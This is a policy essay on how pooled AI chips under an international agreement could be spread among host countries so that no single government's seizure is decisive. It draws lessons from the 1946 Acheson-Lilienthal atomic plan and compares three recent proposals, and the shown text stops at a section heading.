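# Distributing pooled AI chips among several host countries so that no single seizure is decisive

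## Why AI chips might be pooled, and why the host country matters

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Some proposals for international control of AI would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips into a limited number of declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips are doing. The state hosting a facility could use its police or army to seize it. One remedy is to spread the chips over several host states, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory. Whether this works depends largely on how many chips each country hosts, how fast those chips could complete a forbidden piece of work, and how quickly other states could react.

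### Training, inference and how to measure them

Training creates a model by using accelerators to process a huge body of data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, likens training to writing a book and inference to printing copies of it. Writing is a single large effort whose cost doesn't depend on the number of readers, while the cost of printing grows with demand.

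The comparison with a printing press fails in one important way, because the accelerators that serve a chatbot can, for the most part, also train its successor. A pool used only for permitted inference could therefore still be used for training. Inference takes up most of the world's AI computing, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, puts OpenAI's split in 2025 at roughly half inference and half research and development.

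The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Inference has no natural end, so it makes more sense to measure it by the capacity that must be available to serve users, in operations per second. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The exact figure depends on how many bits each number in the calculation has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets it at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, instead compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, and on that measure a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

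No chip reaches its paper speed for long. A convenient round assumption is 10^15 operations per second at peak, of which a training run achieves 40%. The time that a run takes is then

time in seconds = C / (N × 10^15 × 0.4)

where C is the size of the run in FLOP and N is the number of H100-equivalents. One accelerator gets through about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the size above which the MIRI draft would forbid training, needs about 29,000 accelerator-days. A thousand accelerators would finish it in 29 days, and a hundred thousand would finish it in about seven hours if the work divided cleanly among them.

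Any estimate of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. On the round assumption, sixteen H100s would need five years for the same run, whereas Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume the faster 8-bit format and 50% utilisation.

### Why chips are an attractive thing to control

A trained model, its code and its data are all files, and nobody can recall a file once it has been published or stolen. AI chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through them because large clusters are hard to hide, whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, capacity is easy to count, and very few firms can make the chips.

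AI chip production is highly concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore record nearly every new accelerator before it reached a customer.

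The chips are also expensive, and developers use them in large numbers. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a hundred thousand would cost about $3 billion, not counting the building. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its computing drew an estimated 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, and an operation of that size is hard to run in secret.

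Smaller clusters are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. They judge that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Research also keeps reducing the size of the cluster needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations required has fallen by a factor of three each year. Controlling chips therefore works well against very large training runs, but becomes less effective as smaller runs achieve the same results.

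### Why an agreement might gather them together

If states agree to forbid training runs above some size, each needs to know what the others' AI chips are doing. From the outside, a chip running a permitted chatbot looks much like one training a forbidden model. In their draft, Scher and colleagues propose on-site inspections, which are feasible only if the chips are in a manageable number of places. Inspectors in a declared facility can check the work under way, or confirm that the chips are off if nobody can show that their use is safe. Concentrated chips are also easier for other states to disable, which Scher and colleagues count as a way of limiting breakout, a state's rush to complete a forbidden system before anyone can stop it.

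Scher and colleagues see pooling as a way to make up for a weakness in current hardware. If AI chips had tamper-resistant mechanisms that reported how the chips were used, states might be able to monitor them anywhere. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state, and they knew of no significant progress by late 2025. The argument for pooling could therefore weaken later, even if it is sound now.

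Under the MIRI draft's approach to pooling, a large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, if its owner accepted monitoring. Only smaller clusters might have to move into bigger buildings, and their owners would still use them over the network, as cloud customers already do. The pool would therefore consist largely of existing data centres, in the countries where companies happened to build them.

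### The host's hand on the switch

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a regime of this kind would be technically sufficient to keep monitored chips from being used to break an agreement. As a last resort, the operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point, because all the chips sit in controlled facilities. But Koopmanschap and Barten say they leave sovereignty out of their analysis, which is a large omission for the host problem. The switch, the substation and the road to the gate are all on the host's territory, so its government can expel the inspectors and keep the power on.

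The host country matters mainly because it has physical possession of the chips. As Sastry and colleagues point out, whoever holds a chip controls its network connection and power supply, and can exclude every other user by unplugging a cable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of monitoring methods, recommends joint surveillance of a data centre's fences and entrances, mainly to prevent chip smuggling. This helps against theft, but a host that seizes a site can run the chips where they are. It would probably prefer to, because computing depends on local power, cooling and network connections and so, as *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues, cannot be moved freely. For the same reason, the other participants could not plausibly evacuate the chips quickly.

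Ownership by an international body might give pooled chips some legal protection from the host country. The UN Office of Legal Affairs (2024) quotes a rule that UN property anywhere is "immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference", and the UN's agreements with host countries generally include this provision. However, the Office has had to address a claim that the law of armed conflict may at times override the inviolability of UN premises. That claim matters here because a government would be most tempted to seize AI chips during a war.

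An immunity of this kind would still be worth having, because it would make a seizure an unmistakable breach that other governments would find harder to ignore. But it is a promise by the host, and it would not physically prevent the host from taking the chips.

### Owner, operator, user, host

When people discuss who "has" the world's computing power, they tend to conflate owning chips, operating the facility that houses them, using them, and hosting them within one's borders. A different party can do each. For example, an international body could own the chips in a Norwegian facility, while an American cloud company operates the building and a laboratory in Brazil uses the chips over the network. Norway would only be the host, and would have neither paid for the chips nor run any programs on them.

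It is already common for AI developers to use chips that other companies own. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, yet OpenAI is probably the largest user among the leading developers, according to Epoch AI.

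The company that operates a data centre can come from a different country than the one that hosts it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value, a rough proxy for capacity. In such cases, international law gives both countries a claim to jurisdiction, the host under the territorial principle and the company's home country under the nationality principle. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not by itself give a government control, which depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates.

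If Norwegian soldiers seized that imaginary facility, Norway would have the building, the electricity and the chips. The Brazilian laboratory would lose its connection, and the international body would have a strong legal case. The American company would have more leverage, because its engineers know how to run the site and its head office may control passwords and software updates. Washington could order the company to withhold all of that, which might delay Norway's use of the chips. It is hard to say for how long, particularly if Norway had prepared and some of the engineers were its own citizens.

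A plan to guard against seizure has to count chips by the country they are in, but the commonly quoted figures often count something else. American companies control nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, but some of their data centres are abroad. Richardson and colleagues quote a market research company's figure that 54% of worldwide computing capacity is located in the United States. The two figures come from different sources and cover different kinds of equipment, so the difference between them is not meaningful. By either figure, a pool made up of today's data centres would start out heavily concentrated in the United States.

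### Several countries or several sites

Spreading chips across countries is a separate measure from spreading them across sites. If a pool of one million H100-equivalents is split equally among ten sites in one country, that country's government can send troops to all ten on the same morning and seize the whole pool. Under the round assumption used above, and provided that the sites could work together on one job, the pool would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. If each site is in a different country, a single government can seize only 100,000 H100-equivalents. The same run would then take 29 days, which gives everyone else much more time to act.

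Dividing the chips among sites within a country guards against local threats such as a fire, a grid failure, sabotage, a mutinous army unit, or corrupt staff who divert one building's chips to a forbidden run. None of these is likely to strike ten sites at once. But splitting a country's share into smaller buildings does little to protect it from the national government, which controls every site on its territory. A pool with one enormous site in each of ten countries protects fairly well against any one government but poorly against a disaster or an armed faction at any of those sites. A careful design would limit the capacity both in each country and in each building.

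Either kind of division works against the reasons for pooling. Inspectors want few sites to watch, other states want few sites that they might have to disable, and engineers who train a large model want all their accelerators under one roof. The designers of a dispersed pool therefore face four questions. How much capacity can one host state hold before seizing that capacity would be decisive? How many hosts does the pool need, given that some of them might act together? How much slower or more expensive does the division make the large training runs that the agreement permits? And how much harder does it make the inspectors' work?

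## The 1946 plan to distribute atomic plants among nations

Diplomats and scientists faced a similar problem with atomic plants in 1946. That January the UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, needed a negotiating position, and Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official in his department, to develop one. The committee took many of its ideas from a Board of Consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The board included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and members from General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. Their proposal, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came out in March 1946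 and contains the earliest worked-out argument for placing dangerous plants so that no country would gain much by seizing those on its own soil.

### International ownership of the dangerous plants

The consultants thought that inspections alone would not keep nations from building bombs if each ran its own atomic industry. As Wu explains in *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a Congressional Research Service study for a House committee, they believed that atomic power and atomic bombs required much the same processes, so inspectors would often have to guess at a nation's intentions. The work would also take a great many foreign inspectors, whom Americans would resent as much as anyone. And nations competing in an industry that they could readily turn to making bombs would suspect one another and feel tempted to cheat first.

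The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, and own and run the plants that could turn them into explosives. These were the separation plants, which extract the explosive form of uranium, and the large reactors that make plutonium. Nations and companies could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a great advantage of this division was that any national plant of the dangerous kinds would be illegal, so an inspector who found one would not need to establish its purpose.

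The Authority's plants still had to stand on some nation's territory. The consultants expected its charter to contain a plan for the location of plants and stockpiles that would maintain a "strategic balance" among nations. Many countries would want a plant because the large amounts of heat it gave off might one day generate electricity, but security had to come before economics, so the need for balance would determine which countries got one. A chosen country could decide where within its borders a plant would be most useful and how to distribute the electricity. The consultants were content to let countries bid for power reactors that ran on harmless fuel.

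### The argument for a strategic balance

The consultants designed the balance in case their plan failed, either because the United Nations collapsed or because a government decided on war and sent troops into the Authority's plants. They did not think the Authority could stop the troops. A UN guard might be desirable, but it could be little more than a token against the "overwhelming power" of the host nation.

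Similar plants in other countries would protect everyone else. If one nation seized the plants on its soil, the others could take over those on theirs, and the seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage". This protection is bleak, since it neither undoes nor punishes the seizure and could leave several nations preparing for atomic war at once. But it removes much of the reward for breaking the agreement first, and it works even if the United Nations has stopped functioning.

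The consultants also counted on having time to respond to a seizure. The seizure of an international plant would be unmistakable, and they thought it very important that the danger signal be simple and vivid enough for the public to grasp. They estimated that the seized plants would then take a year or more to yield enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. Wu quotes a story that one member of the group told during the drafting to illustrate this. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff, but even with scientists of his own he needs about a year to produce a bomb. In the meantime the other members go to war with him, using conventional weapons, and his atomic plant is their first target.

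The delay depended on what the ruler found in the building. If he found a large stock of pure plutonium, he would only have to make it into bombs. The consultants therefore wanted the Authority to keep stocks as small as sensible engineering allowed and, where practicable, to hold them in dilute or "denatured" form. Denaturing meant contaminating the material so that it could not readily be made into an explosive but could still fuel a reactor. The consultants thought reversing this would be difficult and easy to detect.

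One argument is that equal plants elsewhere allow other nations to match the one that seizes a plant, and the other is that the delay allows them to stop it. Both arguments concern seizure by a single nation, not by a group of allies whose combined plants might exceed everyone else's. The consultants left the negotiators to work out how much any one country could safely hold.

Some people in Washington doubted the year of warning. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the American proposal to the UN commission, and Baruch changed it before presenting it in June 1946. The revised proposal became known as the Baruch Plan. According to Wu, Baruch estimated the warning at three months to a year and thought that new technology might shorten it further. He also said that the public expected too much of denaturing, and he seems to have been right, because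 nobody had demonstrated it in practice by the time Wu wrote. Lilienthal and Acheson conceded that their plan provided only a warning, but argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment, and he added a rule barring Security Council members from vetoing it.

### Location and quotas at the United Nations

The commission adopted most of the American plan, including the idea of a balance. Its second report, of September 1947, proposed that the treaty specify how to distribute plants and stockpiles, so that no location would have a greater share than others and an aggressor would be unlikely to gain a military advantage by seizing them. The new international agency could not set this policy, because where the plants went could affect the security of the whole world. It would only agree with each host country on where to put a plant within its borders.

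A rule about location does not by itself keep the shares equal, since one country's plants could produce or store more than another's. The commission therefore also had to consider quotas. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) has entries for quotas on ore mining and nuclear fuel, and for a special convention, or separate treaty, on quotas. Several of the references are to debates on the Soviet counter-proposals of June 1947, under which an international commission would have inspected plants without owning them. Quotas were evidently discussed even for a scheme that left the plants under national ownership. This is somewhat relevant to AI chips, which companies would probably still own.

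Ten of the commission's twelve members approved its first report in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The same majority approved the second, but the Soviet Union voted against it. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission said it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the three reports, and the General Assembly then approved the majority's plan in a nonbinding vote. The United Nations suspended the talks in November 1949.

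### What Moscow objected to

Wu identifies three main disputes: who should own and inspect the plants, in what order the two sides should make concessions, and whether a violator could use the veto to protect itself. None was about how widely to spread the plants, though the dispute over ownership came close.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let an outside body interfere in a country's internal affairs. Moscow would accept periodic inspections but opposed the permanent stationing of foreign inspectors. One explanation Wu offers is that foreigners in positions of authority might have discovered the Soviet Union's strengths and weaknesses while it was still recovering from the war. The strategic balance was meant to reassure Moscow, but it would have required the Soviet Union to host a substantial share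 of the Authority's plants and their international staff, the kind of foreign presence it feared.

In a separate dispute, Gromyko defended the veto as a founding principle of the United Nations, and Baruch refused to compromise. A strategic balance needs the Security Council less than most schemes do, because each nation can respond to a seizure by taking over the plants on its own soil. The length of the warning connects the veto to the strategic balance. If Baruch was right that the warning might be only three months, the Security Council would have little time to debate, and a single hostile vote could use up that time.

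Poland's position is harder to characterise. It abstained on both reports, and the amendments listed under its name in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's index concern research, the destruction of existing bombs and the veto. None of these amendments would have changed where the plants were to be located.

### The balance that would come later

The dispute over the order of steps bore directly on the balance, because the balance did not yet exist. The American plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge had made the material for the only atomic bombs in the world. The consultants openly acknowledged that other countries had no protection except America's peaceful intentions or secret atomic programmes of their own.

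Acheson's committee nevertheless insisted on a chapter about the transition. There, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presented the same fact as an advantage, assuring American readers that such plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so a breakdown would leave the country "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The Authority would first take control of raw materials around the world and later take over the American plants, on a schedule that governments had yet to negotiate. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. Wu reports that the consultants wrote this chapter reluctantly, because they thought it bad tactics to imply distrust of other nations.

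The Americans had reasons for caution. Vannevar Bush, who had led the country's wartime research, pointed out that the United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946) warned in a top-secret memorandum that anything the United States revealed would help other nations catch up sooner, and wanted the agreed safeguards to determine how much the country disclosed.

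To Soviet leaders, this looked like a plan under which the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up control of its uranium, then wait for the United States to keep a promise. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko complained that the Baruch Plan had a detailed programme for controlling raw materials but no date for controlling the plants that made nuclear fuel. He described it as a kind of international trust that American monopolies would run. The Soviet Union wanted to start with a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months. In 1947 it had also proposed that international control of existing plants begin as soon as the relevant treaty took effect, and it later agreed that control of plants and raw materials could begin at the same time. The United States answered that it would give up its bombs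 once the safeguards in operation gave security to all.

Gromyko had a good point about the plants, although much of his speech was propaganda and delay suited his government, which was building its own bomb. By the consultants' own reasoning, the world would be safe from seizure only when several nations had similar facilities, and until then the United States could have kept what it had. Other countries would have lacked the protection of a balance in the years when they had least reason to trust the agreement.

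Wu attributes the failure of the talks mainly to politics. Each side's plan reflected its own interests and its own idea of a good world order, and American policymakers relied too much on a technical scheme and thought little about what the Soviet Union could accept. By the time the talks stopped, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. This history is evidence against any plan that leaves one country with all the facilities for years, but it is a weak test of the strategic balance itself, because the Authority was never created.

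### The same premises applied to AI chips

The consultants' view of guards applies unchanged to AI chips, because no international force stationed at a data centre could hold off the host's army. Their other premises need adjustment.

**Visibility.** An armed takeover of a data centre would be about as conspicuous as that of a reactor, because the host would have to expel the inspectors. But the consultants made violations easy to detect by banning all national plants of the dangerous kinds. Pooled data centres would do permitted work, so running the chips would not in itself be a breach. A host could try to hide a forbidden training run among the permitted jobs, and the inspectors would again have to work out what a legal facility was really doing. An agreement can make some violations easier to detect by outlawing any large cluster outside the pool. This helps against secret data centres,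 but not against misuse inside the declared ones.

The consultants hoped that atomic fuel could be denatured, meaning put in a form that was good for power stations but useless for bombs. AI chips have no such form today, since most can be used for both training and inference. The nearest equivalent would be a tamper-resistant mechanism that stopped a chip from taking part in a forbidden run. Even a simpler version that only reports how a chip is used is probably years away. The history of denaturing is a good reason not to base the distribution of chips on such a mechanism before it works.

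Keeping stocks of chips small is also hard, because every chip the pool adds to serve its users is another that a host could seize. The 1946 consultants could ask for bomb-grade material to be kept to a minimum because they expected many peaceful uses to run on denatured material.

**Delay.** The year's delay that the consultants expected came from the slowness of an industrial process. Chips are finished products, and a host that had prepared its code and data could use them as soon as it controlled the building and the software. After that, the delay is the length of the training run, which may be days or weeks on a large enough cluster. That length depends on how many chips the host has, so the agreement must create the delay by limiting their number. Governments would also have to tighten the limit regularly. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each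 year, a limit that ensured a year's delay when governments signed the agreement would, one year later, ensure a delay of about four months.

With AI chips, the result would also be harder to undo once the delay ended. An air attack that destroyed the Ruritanian plant after eleven months would still have prevented most of the bombs, but a host can copy a finished AI model to another site in case someone attacks the first.

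Forecasts of this kind have gone badly wrong before. In 1945, Bush and James Conant, another leader of the wartime research, thought the Soviet Union would need three to four years to develop a bomb, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought twenty years was much more likely. It took about four years. An error like Groves's about how much computing a dangerous model requires would eliminate any margin measured in weeks.

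**Equal facilities elsewhere.** Chips suit a balance better than reactors in one way, because they come in small units that inspectors can count and an agreement can allocate precisely. But a country with an equal share of the chips may lack the engineers to use them equally well. The consultants expected knowledge of atomic energy to spread along with the plants. A plan for chips would have to assume that expertise will spread with the chips, or arrange for it to do so.

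A head start also matters more when the race is short. Suppose a nation reacts one month after a rival's seizure and then works at the same speed. If making bombs takes a year, the nation has done eleven-twelfths of the work when the rival finishes, but if training a model takes only 29 days, the rival finishes before the nation has started.

Even an equal distribution of chips would protect other countries against only some dangers. If governments mainly fear that a rival will dominate them with better AI, matching chips would help, much as matching reactors would have. But Scher and colleagues want to keep anyone from building a superintelligence prematurely. On that view, hosts that responded to a seizure by taking over their own chips and racing to catch up would add to the danger. The only useful response would be to stop the first country's training run before it finished.

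## Where current proposals would put the chips

The 1946 consultants left negotiators to work out how much atomic plant each country could safely hold. Proposals to pool AI chips face the same problem, and three recent ones would put the chips in very different places. A draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence would leave most of them in the countries where they already are. A plan for a group of democracies to build advanced AI together would put half of the project's computing power in the United States. The most centralised proposal would gather most of the world's frontier AI computing at one or very few remote sites, which other states could bomb as a last resort.

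### Chips that stay at home

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of the three, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Every party would have 120 days to bring all clusters in its jurisdiction larger than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities on its own territory, which it would declare to the monitoring body. No article gives any country a share of the chips or limits how many it may hold.

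The monitoring body could require a party to consolidate its chips into fewer facilities so that inspection stays feasible. For instance, inspectors might need to be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an international airport. But this power would not move chips to another country, so it would do nothing to prevent the host from seizing them.

Chips could still cross borders through trade. The monitoring body would have to approve each transfer, but sales between parties would be presumed acceptable, so a rich country could buy a steadily larger share of the world's chips. The closest thing to a cap is a power to limit how many AI chips are made worldwide each year, so that no party can stockpile chips and then withdraw, but this would not limit any one country's holdings.

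Scher and colleagues are stricter about the machines that make chips. A party could sell these to another only with the consent of the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, which would consider whether the buyer might later withdraw. They reason that chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. They therefore consider what a country might do with dangerous assets on its soil, but only for chip factories, not for data centres.

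### What the draft treaty provides against a seizure

The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, adds that it might never include anyone else. If the Council found a violation, it could call for sanctions or require the violator to give up its chips. But its decisions require consensus, with no exception for a member accused of a violation, so either country could block a decision against itself.

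Remote shutdown has the same weakness. One of the draft's optional monitoring methods is an on-chip mechanism that would let the Council disable the chips if it could not verify how the host was using them. Even if engineers could secure this mechanism against a host that physically holds the chips, the Council could not use it against either founding member without that member's agreement.

If there were credible evidence that a state was developing superintelligence or was about to, any other party could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres without the Council's permission. It would have to try milder measures first, such as sanctions, except in an emergency. The Council would review the action, and the parties would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression. Baruch wanted punishments that no veto could stop, and this draft would come close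 to providing them by letting each state judge for itself. But a government whose data centre had just been bombed would probably not accept that the attack was justified.

It is also unclear whether a seizure alone would justify an attack. A host that expelled the inspectors would breach the monitoring rules, but the draft's presumption that a state is pursuing superintelligence applies only if the state develops AI beyond the training limits without permission. The host could claim that it had expelled the inspectors as spies and was using the chips only to run chatbots. The 1946 consultants wanted a danger signal too simple to argue about, and the draft could provide one by treating the expulsion of inspectors as sufficient grounds for action.

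For ambiguous cases, the accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because AI develops quickly, and they accept that even five days may be too long. In five days, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, using the earlier round assumption, which is 17 times the size of the largest training run that the draft permits.

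A state could also leave lawfully by giving 12 months' notice and, during that time, either destroying its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or moving them abroad to a place under Council-approved control. This is the only rule in the draft that would take chips away from a host because of what it might do with them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the rule goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. They also mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue nuclear weapons and continued despite sanctions. A government planning to race to superintelligence would be unlikely to give a year's notice and then ship its chips abroad. The rule would at least make clear that a state leaving with its chips had no right to them.

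The commentary lists some stronger measures that the draft does not adopt. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. Another option is to put important facilities in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew from the agreement. This is close to dispersal, but Scher and colleagues give it only one sentence. Moving American chips to Norway, for example, would make them harder for the United States to seize but easier for Norway, which would become the main seizure risk if it held enough of them.

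Scher and colleagues consider the objection that leaving so many chips in existence would let a state break out too quickly. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They prefer to keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and they are optimistic that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. The usefulness of AI is a real argument for keeping the chips, but they give little support for their optimism about enforcement. They calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the training limits, but they do not compare those times with how quickly other governments could respond.

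### Half the chips in the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has almost the opposite aim. It proposes an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The new organisation would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and eventually superintelligence. The author describes the note as closer to work in progress than the research group's usual publications and does not currently plan to continue the research. The author also calls the proposal "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", so its numbers are best read as a first attempt.

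The project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because the chip industry depends on them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. China could join later and buy a stake, but it would not host any of the project's data centres.

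Forethought proposes putting half the chips in the United States because this would make the project more attractive to Washington and because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand than in the other likely founding countries. Both are good reasons for the United States to host a lot of chips, but neither shows that half is a safe amount. Forethought itself worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI, and the plan relies on two other safeguards to prevent this.

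**Kill switches.** Under Forethought's proposal, the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Any one of them could apparently shut the project down, which would be a strong check on the United States but would also let New Zealand halt everything over a trade dispute. Forethought does not specify whether a switch would cut the power, disable the chips or destroy them. If it only cut the power, American troops who held the site could restore it. A switch inside the chips would be harder to bypass, but it would need tamper-resistant hardware that is probably years away. Until then, the switches would be reliable only if the other founders used them before the host isolated the site.

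A model's weights are the parameters needed to run it. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt them and distribute parts to all nine founders, so that unlocking them would require at least two-thirds of the founders to act together. One established method is to encrypt the file and split the key into nine pieces, so that any six can reconstruct the key but five reveal nothing about it. If the United States seized its half of the chips, it would have the machines but not a readable copy of the model.

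This usefully adds to the ideas of 1946, because it protects a finished product as well as the plant that made it. But a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. A well-timed seizure might therefore capture a working copy, unless the chips could keep the weights secret from someone with physical access. The United States could also use the seized chips to train a new model. It would probably have the engineers, since Forethought suggests hiring companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do the work.

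The plain-English draft treaty at the end of the note is weaker than the main proposal. It keeps the equal division of computing power but omits the kill switches and the locked weights. It also allows the half outside the United States to be in a single country. Choosing the hosts for that half is not among the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, which would have 52%, could apparently choose them by itself.

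A more serious gap is that the division applies only to the project's own chips. Members could still buy advanced chips and train models of up to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, without the project's permission. The United States already hosts more computing capacity than any other country, and a government that seized the project's American data centres could probably take over private ones too. It would then have far more computing power than the other side, even if the project's own chips were split equally.

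### A few sites that other states could bomb

The most centralised proposal, published by a single author in 2026, would have an international organisation control most of the world's frontier AI computing and concentrate it in one or very few places. The organisation would start with existing large training centres and might merge them over time. Member states would use its models over the network for approved purposes, under quotas that took account of population and need. As trust grew, they would regain control of more of the computing used to run the models. The proposal does not name a host country or give any country a share of the chips.

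The author considers what would happen if a host kept the chips on its territory. The organisation's main penalty is to cut off a state's access to computing, which is useless against a state that physically holds the computers. Members would therefore have a remote off switch that a minority of them, for example 30%, could trigger. The threshold should be low enough that a large coalition cannot protect a dangerous project by refusing to act, but high enough that a few states cannot abuse the switch. This reasoning supports having a threshold, but not 30% in particular, and the author accepts that the right figure might be above half.

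If the switch failed, states with the necessary weapons could attack the site. The sites would be far from cities so that a missile would kill fewer civilians. The threat of attack is also meant to restrain the organisation if someone captures it.

Remote sites are hard to combine with starting from existing training centres because, as Scher and colleagues point out, data centres are often near cities. They chose not to require remote locations, partly because they think others could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby. If they are right, distance from cities matters less than the remote-site plan implies. But their judgement would be less reassuring if the host defended the building and only a heavy attack could shut it down.

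A single site would also rule out the kind of strategic balance the 1946 consultants wanted, because the host could seize the entire pool. The outcome would then depend on whether the off switch worked and whether other states would dare to attack. An attack would be especially dangerous if the host had nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do. The author is unsure whether the approach as a whole would do more good than harm.

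### Comparing the proposals

| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought | Remote-site plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosts** | Each party hosts the chips already within its jurisdiction | The nine founding members | Not named; one or very few remote sites |
| **Shares** | None set | 50% in the United States, 50% in other founding countries | None set |
| **Shutdown rule** | Optional remote shutdown by the Council, by consensus | Leaders of all founding members have access to kill switches | About 30% of members, as an illustration |
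| **Who holds the weights** | The models' owners; the monitoring body can ask for copies from monitored training runs | All founders hold parts; two-thirds of them must agree to unlock the weights | The organisation develops and controls the models; no detailed rule |
| **Response to a seizure** | Sanctions, sabotage or attack | Kill switches and locked weights | Off switch, then attack |
| **Stated reason for the location** | Few sites are easier to monitor and disable; large data centres can stay where they are | Attracts the United States; cheaper and more expandable electricity | Easier monitoring; fewer civilian deaths in an attack |

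The best-supported idea in the table is that inspectors can watch a few large facilities more easily than many small ones. The proposals give much less guidance on how many chips a single host could safely hold. Only Forethought gives a figure, 50%, which it chose mainly to persuade the United States to join. That may be a sound political judgement, since a project that Washington rejected would not restrain the United States at all. But the political case for 50% does not establish what the United States could do with half the chips, or how long it would take.

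The shutdown rules have a similar gap. Each proposal explains why other countries should be able to switch off the chips, but none shows that a switch would still work once the host controlled the building. Scher and colleagues are the most cautious, since they treat remote shutdown as optional and warn that the owners of current chips could probably bypass remote monitoring. In the other two plans, the switch is a main defence against the host.

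Forethought also overlooks a good argument for its own plan. If the United States seized its half of the project, the other eight founders would still have the other half. Unlocking the model would take six of the nine founders, so the eight could do it without American consent, but the United States could not do it alone. This would be a version of the 1946 strategic balance in which the country that broke the agreement might end up worse off than the others. It would work only if the eight kept complete encrypted copies outside the United States, could run their data centres without American companies, stayed united, and had enough computing power to make up for the private chips on American soil.

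## What makes a seizure decisive

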